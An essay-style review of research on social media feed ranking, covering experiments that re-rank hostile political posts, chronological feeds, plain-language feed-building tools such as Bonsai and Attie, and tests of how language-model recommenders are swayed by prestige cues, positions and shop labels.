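The effects are small, and the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. The result is more convincing because the second experiment, with different people, found a shift of similar size in the opposite direction. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to three years or more of the long rise in American partisan hostility, but that comparison depends as much on how slowly hostility has risen as on how much the feed changes it.

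The two experiments shifted people's feelings by about the same amount, even though moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91% and adding them raised exposure by only 23%. A few very hostile posts may affect people as much as many milder ones do, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

The effects on emotions seem to have been brief. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but the groups did not differ significantly in a survey the next day about how often they had felt various emotions on social media that week. Calm and excitement didn't change at either point.

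In the 2024 version of the paper by Piccardi and colleagues, engagement didn't change significantly. People whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and visited X 1.49 times a day instead of 1.53. The researchers infer that any true effect is small. But if the difference in likes were real, the rate would have fallen by about a sixth, which a company would notice. This half of the experiment, with 727 people, was too small to rule that out.

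A week is also too short to show whether the warmer feelings would last, or whether they would grow if the treatment continued. X's system keeps learning from what people click, so over months it might have started sending these users different posts. The researchers also excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they checked, and the treatment would presumably have affected these people less.

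A platform that adopted this method would have to defend its definition of hostility. GPT-3.5 flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% in Democrats', so the method would move more posts in Republicans' feeds. That difference could come from what X showed each group or from a slant in the model. The effect on warmth did not differ significantly between the parties.

### Six months on three platforms

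*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers used a browser extension on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people. Some people kept the platforms' own ranking, and each of the others got one of five new rankers. The first moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning. The second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that broke stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and the fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both parties would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

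Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.11 points in the earlier experiment, but that figure counts only warmth towards the other party. The gap can also narrow because people feel less warmly towards their own party, as some of these participants did, and whether that is an improvement depends on why their feelings changed.

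Chance could explain the result, because Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. If the rankers had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one test would still pass the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time. But all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Only two rankers had clear effects of their own. The one that also ranked outrage lower had an effect of 0.042 standard deviations, and the one that added news had an effect of 0.044. But people who got the added news reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations, and didn't score better on news knowledge. The stereotype-breaking posts also worsened people's experience. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

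### Limiting the loudest users

Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers there can write the engagement-based ranking themselves instead of guessing how a company's works. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an eight-week experiment that William Brady of Northwestern and colleagues ran with 2,000 American users around the 2024 election. They randomly gave each person an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a feed that reduced the influence of extreme users, who write far more toxic posts than the average person. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

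The engagement feed's largest increases over the chronological one were in outrage and politics, at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. For political posts alone, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a 57.3% increase after the election. These results agree with audits of what X amplifies, and they are stronger evidence about the scoring itself because the researchers controlled the ranking.

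People with the engagement feed came to see others in their network as more hostile to the other party. They didn't post, like or share differently, and hardly anyone in the study engaged with the hostile posts. Brady proposes that small groups write these posts and react to them, and the algorithm then treats their reactions as a reason to show the posts to everyone else.

The university's two accounts conflict on another result. In both, people with the engagement feed misjudged how acceptable their network found toxic posts. The press release quotes Brady as saying that they underestimated others' disapproval, while Kellogg Insight reports that they overestimated it. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with Brady's suggestion that toxic posts look unwelcome because they attract angry replies.

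The feed that limited extreme users showed less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. According to Kellogg Insight, the algorithm did not assess what posts said and only reduced the visibility of accounts that engagement-based ranking usually amplifies. That would avoid some of the dispute about defining hostility. But Northwestern University describes an algorithm that also lowered the probability of toxic posts, and if that was part of the design, it would require assessing what posts said. Bluesky's users lean left, so users of a more evenly divided platform might respond differently.

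### Switching the algorithm off, and on

The largest early experiments tested a simpler change. Around the 2020 American election, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of studies of Facebook and Instagram. One of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave some users a chronological feed for three months.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the new feed cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half but raised content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) adds that people saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. They also spent much less time on both platforms. Yet neither their affective polarization nor their political knowledge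 changed significantly. Two other experiments in the series, one that hid reshared posts and one that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third, didn't change political attitudes either.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) dispute the control group that Guess and colleagues used. They point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the control group's feed changed during the experiment. In separate Facebook data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in that period. They argue that much of the algorithm's apparent advantage over the chronological feed may have come from these temporary measures.

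This criticism seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation. It bears less directly on the finding about polarization, since nobody has shown that the usual feed would have polarized people more. But it does mean that the chronological feed was compared with an unusually careful version of the algorithm. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, an outside observer of the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta's influence over the agenda had limited the researchers' independence.

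Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

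Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved some opinions to the right. Of the people who switched, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also gave more weight to issues such as immigration and crime, and viewed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, less favourably. On an index of all these policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th if opinions follow a bell curve.

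Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though that part of the experiment had three times as many participants. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow, which they keep when they turn the algorithm off. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists, and people who switched it on began to follow conservative ones. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have had about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

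This explanation isn't certain, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who don't. Gauthier and colleagues got the same result after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they didn't measure traits such as a desire for control. The shift in opinion appears to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Affective polarization didn't change in either direction.

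### Why the results differ

The findings of Piccardi and colleagues and those of the earlier Facebook and Instagram study can both be right, because the experiments changed different things and measured different outcomes. Science Media Centre Spain, however, presented the newer findings as contradicting the earlier ones.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of treatment | Main result for attitudes |
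|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | No clear change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | No clear change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | Some opinions moved right; polarization unchanged |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | 1 week | About 2 points warmer towards the other party |
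| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankers | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 points narrower |
| Northwestern University | Engagement-based instead of chronological | 8 weeks | Network seemed more hostile |

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues cut only the kind of post they thought would polarize people, and cut nearly all of it. If hostile posts cause hostility, this targeted change should have a clearer effect than a switch to a chronological feed.

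The accounts people follow can explain why turning the algorithm off doesn't change their opinions. They can't fully explain why affective polarization stayed the same, because Gauthier and colleagues also found no change in it when people turned the algorithm on. X's ranking raised the conservative share of political posts by only 2.5 percentage points, and opinions about current news may change more easily than feelings about a party someone has disliked for years.

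If re-ranking steadily reduced hostility, six months of it should have had a much larger effect than a week. Stray and colleagues found an effect of roughly the same size after six months, though their rankers were gentler and their participants had less politics in their feeds to begin with. The effect may appear quickly and then level off, or it may fade, in which case the six-month figure is the part that remains. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running one ranker and measuring people repeatedly.

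Sample size also matters, because a null result only means that any effect was too small to detect. Guess and colleagues designed their Facebook and Instagram study to detect changes in affective polarization of about 0.032 standard deviations or more. The average effect in the six-month experiment was 0.027, so their study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people or, at Meta, tens of thousands, while everyone else kept the old ranking. A participant with a calmer feed still had friends who saw angry posts. Like the audits, the experiments also couldn't measure how ranking changes what people write. The effects could be several times larger if a platform changed everybody's feed, but these experiments can't show whether they would be. Researchers use simulated platforms to explore such questions.

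### What a calmer feed costs the platform

Companies will be more willing to adopt a different ranking if it doesn't lose them users, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, and turning on X's algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. In the six-month experiment, the new rankers cut use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.20, but raised use of X by 0.32. Stray and colleagues conclude that X's existing ranking, at least, was not the best at holding people's attention, and that a platform can sometimes do better for society without losing business.

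The platforms' own experiments are a reason to measure these downsides over a long period. After a workshop with people from industry and universities, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected public evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back. They also found that platforms can improve retention further by adding signals of post quality or users' survey answers about individual posts.

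A platform may therefore lose engagement at first and gain it back later. Suppose someone visits five times a week and clicks on 20 posts per visit, or 100 posts a week. With better posts and less bait, the clicks fall to 18 per visit, and a week-long experiment records a 10% loss. If the person finds the feed more worthwhile and after some months visits six times a week, the weekly total rises to 108. In this invented example, a manager who judges every change by a short test might reject one that would increase engagement over time.

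This argument is a limited moral defence of better ranking. Companies choose which of their experiments to publish, and they have more reason to publish those in which quality and profit go together. Retention, like engagement, is not the same as welfare. And when a quality signal drives users away over the long run, this evidence gives a company no reason to keep it.

### A right to switch the algorithm off

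The Australian government announced its "my feed, my way" plan in September 2026, and the plan was still under consultation that month. It would require social media companies to let people opt out of algorithmic feeds and see posts from friends, family and the pages they follow. According to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), the planned legislation would also let the government fine companies that fail to protect young users from harmful content.

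Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected that the app would be far less engaging and interesting without ranking, and that creators who rely on it to reach an audience would suffer. Meta has an obvious interest in the matter, but its 2020 experiment supports the first half of his objection, since people with chronological feeds spent less time on Instagram. That doesn't show whether they were worse off. According to Northwestern University, people on Bluesky had a positive experience with a chronological feed. The Australian plan would let people choose whether to switch ranking off, so anyone who found the result dull could switch it back on.

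Mosseri's point about creators is stronger, because a feed of followed accounts gives newcomers few ways to be found. But ranking also reduces some creators' audiences. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts by news organizations were 58% less common in X's ranked feed than in the chronological one, while entertainment accounts gained. An opt-out would shift attention from one group to another, and the size of the shift would depend on how many people used it. Lisa Harrison, a media lecturer at Flinders University, told eNCA about a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalized recommendations.

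The case for an opt-out rests mainly on people's right to decide what directs their attention. The experiments give little reason to expect that an opt-out would reduce political hostility. People who switch the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, and on Facebook a chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content. The changes that did reduce hostility still ranked posts, but with a different aim. The Australian plan, as reported, offers only a choice between the company's ranking and no ranking. A law that also required platforms to allow outside ranking systems would let people choose something like the feeds that Piccardi, Stray and Brady tested. At present, the browser extensions used in two of those experiments work only on computers, while most people read social media on their phones.

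## User studies and products in which people direct feeds in plain language

A right to use outside ranking systems is of little use to people who can't tell those systems what they want. Lazar and colleagues expect plain language to make this easy. Researchers have since built several systems that take plain-language instructions, and Bluesky and Meta have released products that do too. In the studies, people could usually move a feed in the direction they wanted, but they often didn't foresee what else their instructions would do, and many had little interest in revising them further.

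### Turning a sentence into a score

A language model can read a request and a post and judge how well they match, but no platform can afford to do this for every item it holds each time somebody types a sentence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a cheaper method that fits inside a conventional recommender. It adds one term to the usual formula:

*score* = *usual weighted sum* + *weight* × *predicted fit between the item and the request*

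Most of the work happens before any user asks for anything:

1. A language model writes thousands of sample requests of the kind that users might make.
2. Another language model scores how well particular items match each request.
3. Engineers train a pair of lighter models to reproduce those scores. As in Instagram's fetching stage, the models produce lists of numbers, here one for each request and one for each item, and the company stores the item lists in advance.
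4. When a user types a request, the system computes one new list and compares it with the stored ones.

To compare two lists, the system multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for how instructive something is and one for how hostile. Real lists are far longer, and their numbers don't have such clear meanings. The request "teach me something, no fights" might become (1, −1). An explainer with the list (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a quarrel with (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. This arithmetic takes so little computation that the system can run it over a whole catalogue, so a request can affect which items the system fetches, which isn't possible with tools that only re-rank a feed.

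Carroll and colleagues tested the method on films with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each user spent eight minutes looking for things to watch with filters for genre and decade, and another eight with the same filters plus a box for requests.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control, from 1 to 7 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences, from 1 to 7 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
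| Satisfaction with the films suggested, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Suggested films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Suggested films already seen | 15% | 5% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "interested" could easily be due to chance. Carroll and colleagues conclude that people gained control without engaging less, but a test of 19 film enthusiasts could detect only a large drop in engagement. The system also gave the request far more weight than past ratings. It ranked the films once by fit with the request and once by the person's past ratings, then combined the two positions with a weight of 0.995 on the request. If the two weights add up to 1, one place in the ranking by request counted as much as 199 places in the ranking by past ratings. A company that adopted the method could make the weight on requests so small that they hardly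 mattered. Carroll and colleagues point out that the company could instead let users set the weight.

### Choosing from a list of 78 values

An empty text box is little help to people who don't know what to ask for. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) instead offered people a list of values to choose from. They gathered 145 values from six published lists, including classic psychological surveys and a study of what Reddit communities care about. They kept those that a model could detect in a single post and merged the ones that tended to appear together, which left 78.

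One browser extension collects about 70 posts from a person's For You feed on X. The person chooses values and gives each a weight between −1 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then marks each value as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2) in each post, and the extension multiplies the marks by the weights and adds the results to score the post. If someone sets wisdom at 1 and spam at −0.5, a post with strong wisdom and a little spam scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The model agreed with human raters 81% of the time on whether a value was present at all.

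In an experiment with 257 X users, 44 people could use all 78 values and the others could use only one of the six original lists. Everyone had ten minutes to adjust their feed. The people with all 78 values set weights for about half of them on average, and 32% set a weight for even the least popular value. Kolluri and colleagues take this as a reason to offer a long list. People may also have moved sliders just because they were there, and the researchers didn't ask whether anyone liked the new feed better than the old one.

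The average weight on equality was 0.50 among people who saw it in a short list and only 0.07 among those who saw the full menu. The weight on adherence to norms was about zero with the short list and −0.30 with the full menu. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that a longer menu lets people be more precise, for example by choosing tolerance or broad-mindedness instead of equality. That is plausible, but it also means the values an agent records depend on the options it offers, which fits Kanwal and Tran's warning that asking about preferences helps form them.

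People also could not always tell from a value's name how it would change their feed. In a separate study with 12 people, one participant's first re-ranking filled the feed with politics, and the participant had to work out which of the chosen values had caused it. Ten of the 12 still preferred the full menu to a single list.

### What people forget to mention

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an interviewer that questions people about the feed they want before creating it. Librarians question readers for a similar reason, since a reader's first question is rarely the one they need answered. The interviewer uses OpenAI's GPT-5 and asks one question at a time, first about the feed's purpose, then about topics, and finally about qualities such as tone and depth. After each answer, the person says whether that preference is mild, ordinary or essential.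 The model then writes a detailed description of the feed. A first pass removes irrelevant posts, and a second rates the rest against the description.

The researchers recruited 400 Americans who regularly used X and paid each $11 for about 40 minutes. Everyone first described a feed in their own words. Half then went through the interview, while the other half wrote a second description after reading advice on what to consider. Each person then compared the two resulting feeds, both drawn from the same pool of up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, without being told which was which.

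| How people made the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Advice alone made no clear difference, so the benefit seems to come from being asked questions. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and 50% of those in the feeds from their own first attempts. They didn't find the interview more mentally demanding than writing a second description, and it frustrated them slightly less, though some complained about waiting for the model to reply.

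People's first descriptions of the feeds they wanted left out details that seem obvious in hindsight. One person asked for scores, injuries and trades in "different sports" and got a feed full of soccer, but mainly wanted American football, basketball and baseball. Another asked for news of "my community" without saying where it was. Few people thought to exclude advertising, and nobody could be expected to exclude something as specific as a post about a sick dog before seeing one.

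The interview caused a different problem by collecting too many conditions. Some people found the resulting feeds repetitive. One Star Wars fan got posts that seemed to have nothing to do with Star Wars, probably because few posts were about it and the model gave credit for meeting the fan's other conditions. A handful of people got no posts at all. Popowski and colleagues partly blame their limited stock of posts, but on any network, an interviewer that never checks which posts exist will lead people to expect posts the feed can't supply.

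Interviewed participants also rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did. The interview may have helped them discover what they wanted, or it may have made them pickier. Many participants echoed the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them, so whoever writes the interviewer's examples has some influence over what people ask for, even if the agent follows every request faithfully. The study lasted only one sitting, so it can't show whether the feeds people preferred that day would have suited them a month later.

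### Noticing and repairing mistakes

No interview can anticipate everything, so people also need ways to correct a feed while they use it. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *Pilot*, built a Bluesky feed with several kinds of control. After a first study with seven people, they had ten people try three versions in sessions of about 75 minutes:

- The simplest version had buttons on each post for seeing more or less like it.
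- The middle version added filters for keywords and authors, a box for plain-language requests, and a list of stored preferences that the user could edit.
- The fullest version added matching by topic instead of exact words, numerical weights, clickable topics inside posts, explanations of why a post appeared, and a way to return to earlier settings.

All three used the same ranking program. A language model turned requests into proposed rules, and no rule took effect until the user accepted it.

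Instructions had unintended effects in every version. One participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system recorded a dislike of art and design. Another excluded a dietary term by keyword, which emptied the feed, then got the posts back by switching the rule to topic matching. After a few presses of "prefer" on posts about food, the feed showed almost nothing else. Six of the ten participants noticed by reading their feeds that a change had gone too far, which suggests that people would benefit from previewing a rule before it takes effect.

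A more capable agent would avoid some of these errors. It wouldn't search the title of every physics paper for the phrase "quantum physics", as one participant realized a keyword rule would. It might also ask why somebody disliked a post. But it would still have to guess how much more food content a person wanted, and the person might not know until they had seen too much of it.

In the fullest version, nine of the ten participants used the buttons but only four wrote a request in plain language, because the others had already got what they wanted by other means. Everyone had learned the buttons first, which may have encouraged their use. Several participants thought they would use language to set up a feed or change its general direction, and buttons to make small corrections while reading.

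Six participants wanted more variety or balance, but no version let them ask for it directly. One wanted about 10% of the posts chosen without regard to their wishes. The systems of Carroll, Popowski and Kolluri also score each post separately, so they can't handle a request about the overall mix either. Such requests are the best reason to build the agent that Lazar and colleagues describe, which would keep a record of what the feed had already shown.

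### How much work people will do

Only one of these projects followed people for more than a session. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, gave 15 Bluesky users a tool for building feeds, which they used for a median of 11 days. All but one were academics. The tool works in four stages:

1. A language model reads a description of the feed and proposes accounts, lists and searches to draw on, along with rules about what to include or leave out. The user can edit all of these.
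2. The tool fetches recent posts from those sources, and checks for new ones every half hour.
3. A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the written rules, and the tool drops any post that scores 0.
4. The tool orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, in a mix that the user chooses.

The 15 people built 36 feeds. Separate raters compared a sample of posts with the users' instructions and judged 70% relevant and 7% to be things the user had asked not to see. Four participants worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were content with their first attempt and barely changed it. For the other six, the first feed wasn't good enough, and they either gave up on it or did better with a new one. The most enthusiastic participants had often built feeds before and were used to writing rules by hand. One participant was happy with a feed of science news but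 still described the difficulty: "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control."

Bonsai also let people like whatever they wished without changing what they saw next. On an ordinary feed, a like affects later recommendations, so people think twice before liking a friend's post about football. But writing instructions made some choices uncomfortable. One participant wanted to see less of a political conflict for the sake of their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it. Another disliked writing the rules for an echo chamber, even though they knew their ordinary feed was one too. Advocates of attentional agency want people to make such choices deliberately, but these participants found it unpleasant to do so.

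Participants in the *Pilot* study made similar predictions about themselves. Seven of the ten expected to press buttons constantly but to open their stored preferences only every week or two. Five said that curating a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening one. Four found a version with fewer controls more demanding because they couldn't tell what their actions would do. But the number who said the controls got in the way of reading rose from one with the simplest version to three with the middle one and five with the fullest.

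Volunteers for studies like these are probably more interested in controls than most people, who rarely use the ones that platforms already offer. Many Bluesky users seem to prefer to let someone else do the work. On *Bluesky Custom Feeds*, a page advertising its tool for building feeds from visual rules, Graze claims 6,500 feeds and 12 million users. If those numbers are right, there are about 1,800 users for every feed, and nearly all of them are reading a feed that someone else designed. Shared feeds, such as a library's feed for its town, require almost no effort from most readers.

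The evidence doesn't settle whether people who are more satisfied with their feeds also spend more time on them. The Letterboxd users were more satisfied when they could make requests, but marked about the same share of films as interesting. In the Bonsai study, people opened their feeds between 8 and 264 times a week, and frequency was a poor guide to enthusiasm. One participant, who praised the tool for doing in five minutes what used to take hours, opened the feeds 31 times a week. Another, who eventually returned to the ordinary feed of followed accounts, had opened them 41 times a week. None of the five projects compared people's total time on a platform before and after they could direct their feeds, the figure a company would look at first.

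### Written wishes and recorded behaviour

A written description could be pleasant to use and still predict a person's choices badly. In earlier studies, news readers' stated interests matched what they read only weakly overall, but written profiles did about as well as a standard method based on past ratings.

The newer studies add only a little to this. Popowski and colleagues built feeds from interviews, without behavioural data, and people liked more than half of the posts in them. But the study compared these feeds with ones built from shorter descriptions, not with a feed trained on the same person's clicks. Carroll and colleagues used past ratings, and adding requests raised the share of films that people marked as interesting by only two percentage points. The clearest gain was that people were shown fewer films they had already watched. Past ratings are a good guide to the kind of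 film someone likes, including many they have already seen, but people can use a request to say what they want tonight.

A better test would show the same people posts chosen using their written wishes, using their behaviour, and using both, and ask them again a week later which posts had been worth their time. Until someone runs such a test, the safest reading is that written wishes can replace some behavioural data with a modest loss of accuracy, and that people can use them to express things their behaviour never reveals.

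### Attie, "Dear Algo" and "Your Algorithm"

Bluesky introduced Attie, an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude, in March 2026. It first built feeds to match users' descriptions of what they wanted to read. In July, it gained a research mode called Quests, which analyses trends and communities on the open network that Bluesky belongs to, according to Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reports in *Bluesky's Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites* that by October people could also use it to make games, quizzes, polls and small websites, but still calls the tool experimental.

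Begeek links the July expansion to Bluesky's slowing growth and its search for new income. That is a reason for caution, because a company that needs money may be tempted to let an agent that chooses what people read serve advertisers too. Some users distrust the project for other reasons. In late October, dame.is wrote in *On Attie, atproto, and AI* about several contentious conversations on the network in the preceding weeks.

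Meta's two features adjust feeds that the company already runs. When "Dear Algo" launched on Threads in early 2026, users could write a public post that began with those words and named something they wanted to see more or less of. The request affected their feed for three days, and other people could repost it to apply it to their own feeds. Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" for its short videos in late 2025. It shows people a list of topics that Meta has inferred from their activity and lets them add topics or ask to see less of one. Meta extended both features in June 2026.

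A public request that lasts three days is about right for a football tournament, but too short for "help me understand people who vote differently from me". It is also a poor way to ask for fewer posts about a painful subject, such as dieting or pregnancy, because it reveals the problem to everyone. A list of topics is more private and lasts longer, but it covers only what a post is about, not how its author treats people. Someone who wants political arguments without contempt can't ask for that by adding or removing "politics".

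With both features, Meta still fetches the posts, predicts engagement and decides how much weight a request gets relative to those predictions. El Malki and colleagues warn that such tools could become "user agency theatre", which gives people an impression of control while companies carry on much as before. Meta could address this concern by publishing how many people use the features and how much a typical request changes what they see.

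### How close these systems come to an agent of one's own

Lazar and colleagues want agents that can act on the values people state, let people inspect and correct the choices made for them, and work without mass surveillance or the platform's permission. MySky, a Bluesky feed run by the team behind the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, also belongs in the comparison. It had over 60,000 daily users in September 2026, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*.

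| System | Takes wishes in plain language | Keeps settings the user can correct | Can manage without tracking the user | Independent of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MySky | Planned | Yes, as adjustable weights | Partly | Yes |
| Attie | Yes | Yes, as a feed | Unclear | No |
| "Dear Algo" | Yes | No, requests expired after three days | No | No |
| "Your Algorithm" | By topic | Yes, as a list of topics | No | No |

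Attie's position is the hardest to judge. Bluesky controls it, which makes it a platform agent in Lazar's terms, and it runs on a model owned by Anthropic. But likes and follows on Bluesky are public, and anyone can build a competing agent that reads the same posts. A user who loses trust in Attie can therefore switch to another agent, whereas the only option for someone who dislikes "Dear Algo" is to stop using it.

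MySky gives its users more direct control over ranking than any of the company products. Its settings show where posts come from and how much weight each part of the ranking formula has. By default, predicted engagement has the same weight as a measure of how constructive a post is, and users can lower either weight. A panel shows how each post got its rank. MySky still learns from people's behaviour to predict engagement and find posts, and in September its plain-language option was still "coming soon". Users therefore have to express their wishes as weights. One participant in the *Pilot* study found this easier than putting wishes into words, while another set the weights almost at random.

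Bonsai meets all four conditions in principle, but it was a prototype for 15 people and used a large OpenAI model to judge every post. El Malki and colleagues say this would be too slow and expensive for a large platform. They suggest that language models should help people set and refine their goals while cheaper models do most of the ranking, which is close to what Carroll and colleagues built. An independent group running such a system would also need an up-to-date index of everyone's posts. According to AT Protocol, running MySky's whole system costs thousands of dollars a month, though the project lets other developers use its version instead. A university or a newspaper could afford that cost, but few individuals could, so most people's agents would depend on an index that someone else maintains.

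## Tests of language-model recommenders for bias, error and manipulation

Researchers who prepare the options themselves can see what a model passed over, whereas people who try out a feed can judge only the posts it shows them. These researchers have found four kinds of fault, which could affect a user's own agent as much as a platform's. Models choose differently because of irrelevant details, invent facts that are later treated as data, accept misleading claims from sellers, and slant their advice without disclosing it.

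### When a cue outweighs quality

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models pick the best of five options in three tasks: choosing a research paper, a product and a job candidate. They designed the options so that one was better by a small, known margin. In the hiring task, the best candidate met all three criteria (education, experience and skills), while each rival met exactly two. Each model chose once from the plain options and once after the researchers had added a flattering detail to one of the weaker options. The table shows how often the models picked the best option before and after the detail was added.

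| Detail added to a weaker option | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper: a famous institution | 92.5% → 60% | 95% → 57% | 94% → 84% | 85% → 68% |
| Product: an impressive brand | 86.5% → 76.5% | 93.5% → 84.5% | 86% → 77.5% | 89.5% → 84% |
| Candidate: a chief executive's recommendation | 64.5% → 44% | 83.5% → 41.5% | 82% → 73.5% | 80% → 74.5% |

A recommendation can outweigh a small difference in quality between candidates. Suppose a model in effect gives a candidate one point for each criterion met and 1.5 points for a recommendation. The best candidate meets three criteria, has no recommendation and scores 3. A recommended rival who meets two criteria scores 3.5 and gets the job, but one who meets a single criterion scores 2.5 and loses. These points are invented, but GPT-4o behaved in much the same way. A recommendation cut its accuracy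 from 85% to 73.5% when rivals fell short by one criterion, but its accuracy stayed at about 99% when they fell short by two.

Many choices in a feed are probably between posts of similar quality, since few people could say which of two good explainers is better. Readers lose little when a recommender makes such a choice based on a cue, but an author whose posts are repeatedly passed over this way can lose most of their audience.

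A genuine recommendation is some evidence of quality, and sensible employers take it into account. The models erred by giving an unverified claim more weight than a requirement they could check. Conventional recommenders have a related fault, because past clicks raise an item's ranking regardless of its quality. But a seller can invent a sales figure in one sentence, which is easier than faking thousands of clicks.

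Small changes in accuracy on this benchmark mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in the hiring task ranged from 56.5% to 91% across the tests even with no cue added. The largest drops are harder to dismiss as noise, and they don't suggest that newer models resist the cues better. Gemini 3 Pro lost more accuracy than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the famous-institution cue and with the recommendation cue. Training a model to reason step by step helped only a little. Warning a model to beware of bias and judge quality helped more, and reduced GPT-4o's loss with the famous-institution cue from 10 points to 3.5.

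### Positions and labels in a shop

Models can also respond to things unrelated to the product. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomized positions, labels, prices and ratings to measure the effect of each separately. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then shopped for "a typical person".

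Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini all favoured products in the top row. If Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 also favoured the left-hand column, and Gemini the right-hand side. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain list instead of a web page. A conventional ranker scores each item separately, so the order of the items doesn't affect its scores. But it learns from people's choices, and people also tend to choose items near the top.

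Labels also had large effects. If a product had a 10% chance of selling, the shop's "Overall Pick" label raised that to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. The lower odds for sponsored products may benefit the buyer. The effect of the "Overall Pick" label is more worrying, because the platform decides which products get it and could use it to steer even a user's own agent.

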